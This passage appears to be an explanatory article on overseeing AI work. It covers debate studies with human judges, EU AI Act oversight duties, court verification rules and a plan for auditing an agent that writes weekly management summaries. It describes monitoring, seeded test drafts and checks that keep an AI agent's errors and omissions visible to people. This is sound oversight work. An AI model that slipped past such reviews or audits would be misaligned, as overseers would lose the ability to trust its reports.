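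Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. When the adviser argued against people who had started with the right answer, only 49.3% of their final answers were still right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar subjects, such as the safety of "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They recruited people so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single adviser again did not improve it. Based on the percentages, about 92 people apparently judged these debates, too few to show that 57.6% is better than a coin toss. The debate group also started ten points below the adviser group, so it had more room to improve.

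Combining the votes of several people who had read the debate raised accuracy further, to about 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting them discuss the debate with one another did not raise it further. Debate did not consistently help when weaker language models were the judges, so a firm can't assume that a cheap model could replace the human judge.

In both experiments, the researchers knew the right answers and hid them from the judges. Some office questions also have right answers that the manager doesn't know, such as whether a quotation expires on Wednesday. But there may be no right answer to whether to buy the desks, in which case nobody can measure whether a debate has brought the manager closer to the truth. Neither experiment tested whether debate helps with omissions, but it might, because a model arguing against a purchase would have a reason to mention the expiry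 date.

A small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) shows how hard it is to evaluate AI help when there is no right answer. Four people read the same AI critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped the four raters see the paper's real quality, or it may have pulled them all toward the same opinion. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because it used only one paper and had no correct rating to compare against.

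### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced at activeMind.legal) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

The article doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products such as machinery. Euronews (2025) lists analyzing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of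 high-risk uses. Most agents that write memos or slide decks would fall outside these categories, but an agent that rated individual employees in its weekly summary might not, because Annex III covers some uses in employment.

Article 14 of the AI Act sets no minimum detection rate. Gan and Gan note that Article 26 requires firms to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, but doesn't specify how to maintain that competence once AI does the routine work. They also cite research in which training and instructions failed to prevent automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the duty to make overseers aware of this bias is difficult to enforce, and that the Act focuses on developers and neglects the system's design and the circumstances of its use.

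The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, advises lawyers to verify AI output in proportion to the task and the tool. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone who files AI-assisted documents to review them carefully and make sure they contain no fabricated material. A signature certifies the review, and the court may punish a signer who didn't do the review. The rule also covers people who represent themselves.

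Lawyers can check for fabricated cases by searching a database, but other errors are harder to rule out. If a draft contains three subtle errors and a reviewer has an independent 60% chance of catching each, the chance of catching all three is 0.6³, or about 22%. At the physicians' detection rate of about a third, it is about 4%. Reading a draft carefully therefore satisfies a duty to review it, but can't guarantee that it is free of errors, especially omissions.

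A firm can meet its duty to verify work in proportion to the risk only if it knows how often a tool fails at a particular task. Williams argues that this evidence barely exists for legal AI, and that small private tests can't replace shared, regularly updated ones. Still, a firm that audits its own work would know more about how often its tools fail than one that relies on signatures.

### A plan for a weekly management summary

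Suppose a firm has seven departments that each write a weekly report. An agent reads the reports, the sales ledger and the project tracker, then writes a two-page summary for five executives. An analyst used to spend five hours a week on this. The figures in this plan are invented.

The agent may send its draft only to a reviewer, and it can't edit the ledger or contact customers. The executives agree to read the underlying report before they approve spending or cancel a project because of something in the summary. Each week then follows the same steps:

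1. Before the agent starts, each department head lists up to three things that the executives need to know. The agent doesn't see the lists.
2. The agent writes the summary and links each statement to its source.
3. A program confirms that the agent opened every file and that the figures match the ledger. An AI checker looks for each item on the department heads' lists, much as the four-step check does with medical facts.
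4. The reviewer looks into any missing items, opens the links for the statements most likely to affect a decision, and opens five other links at random.
5. The reviewer skims the source pages that no sentence cites, makes corrections and sends the summary with a note of what the checks covered.

The note could read "All figures match the ledger; I checked 15 of 60 statements against their sources." Executives would learn more from this than from a signature.

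The reviewer can use the same break-even comparison as Lijo to choose which links to open. Suppose each lookup takes two minutes. If a wrong meeting date would waste 20 minutes, the date is worth checking only if more than 10% of such dates are wrong. If a wrong cash balance would waste 20 hours, the balance is worth checking if more than about 0.2% of such balances are wrong.

Department heads may leave their own failures off their lists, so the plan also needs an independent audit. Once a month, a colleague from another department reads the week's reports without seeing the summary, talks to a few staff and writes down the ten most important facts. After a year, the firm can compare 120 facts with the summaries. If six are missing, the agent and its reviewer together omit about 5% of what a well-informed colleague considers important. Even if twelve summaries in a row have no omissions,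 up to 22% of all summaries could still have one. Taking turns as the auditor would also give reviewers regular practice without the agent.

Each month, the colleague also gives the reviewer a practice draft with three wrong statements and one omission. Practice drafts never go to the executives. Suppose the reviewer catches 27 of the 36 wrong statements over a year but only two of the 12 omissions. The firm should then spend less time rereading drafts and more on improving the department heads' lists. The reviewer knows these are tests, so the detection rate in ordinary weeks is probably lower.

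The plan takes about two hours a week: 21 minutes for the department heads, 45 for the reviewer, and an average of 42 for the audit and 14 for the practice drafts. The firm still saves nearly three of the analyst's five hours, minus whatever time the executives spend on the underlying reports.

None of these checks shows whether a recommendation is good, so the agent's summary doesn't include recommendations. If the executives want advice on whether to cancel a project, one model could argue for canceling it and another against, with links to the source files. After reading both arguments, the executives would vote before discussing the decision. The firm should treat this as an experiment, since the debate studies used questions with known answers.

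If an audit finds an omission that would have changed a decision, the executives go back to reading the full reports on that subject until the firm has fixed the cause. If a year of audits finds very little, the reviewer can open fewer links. When the firm switches to a new model, it starts counting audit results again, because the old ones came from a different agent.
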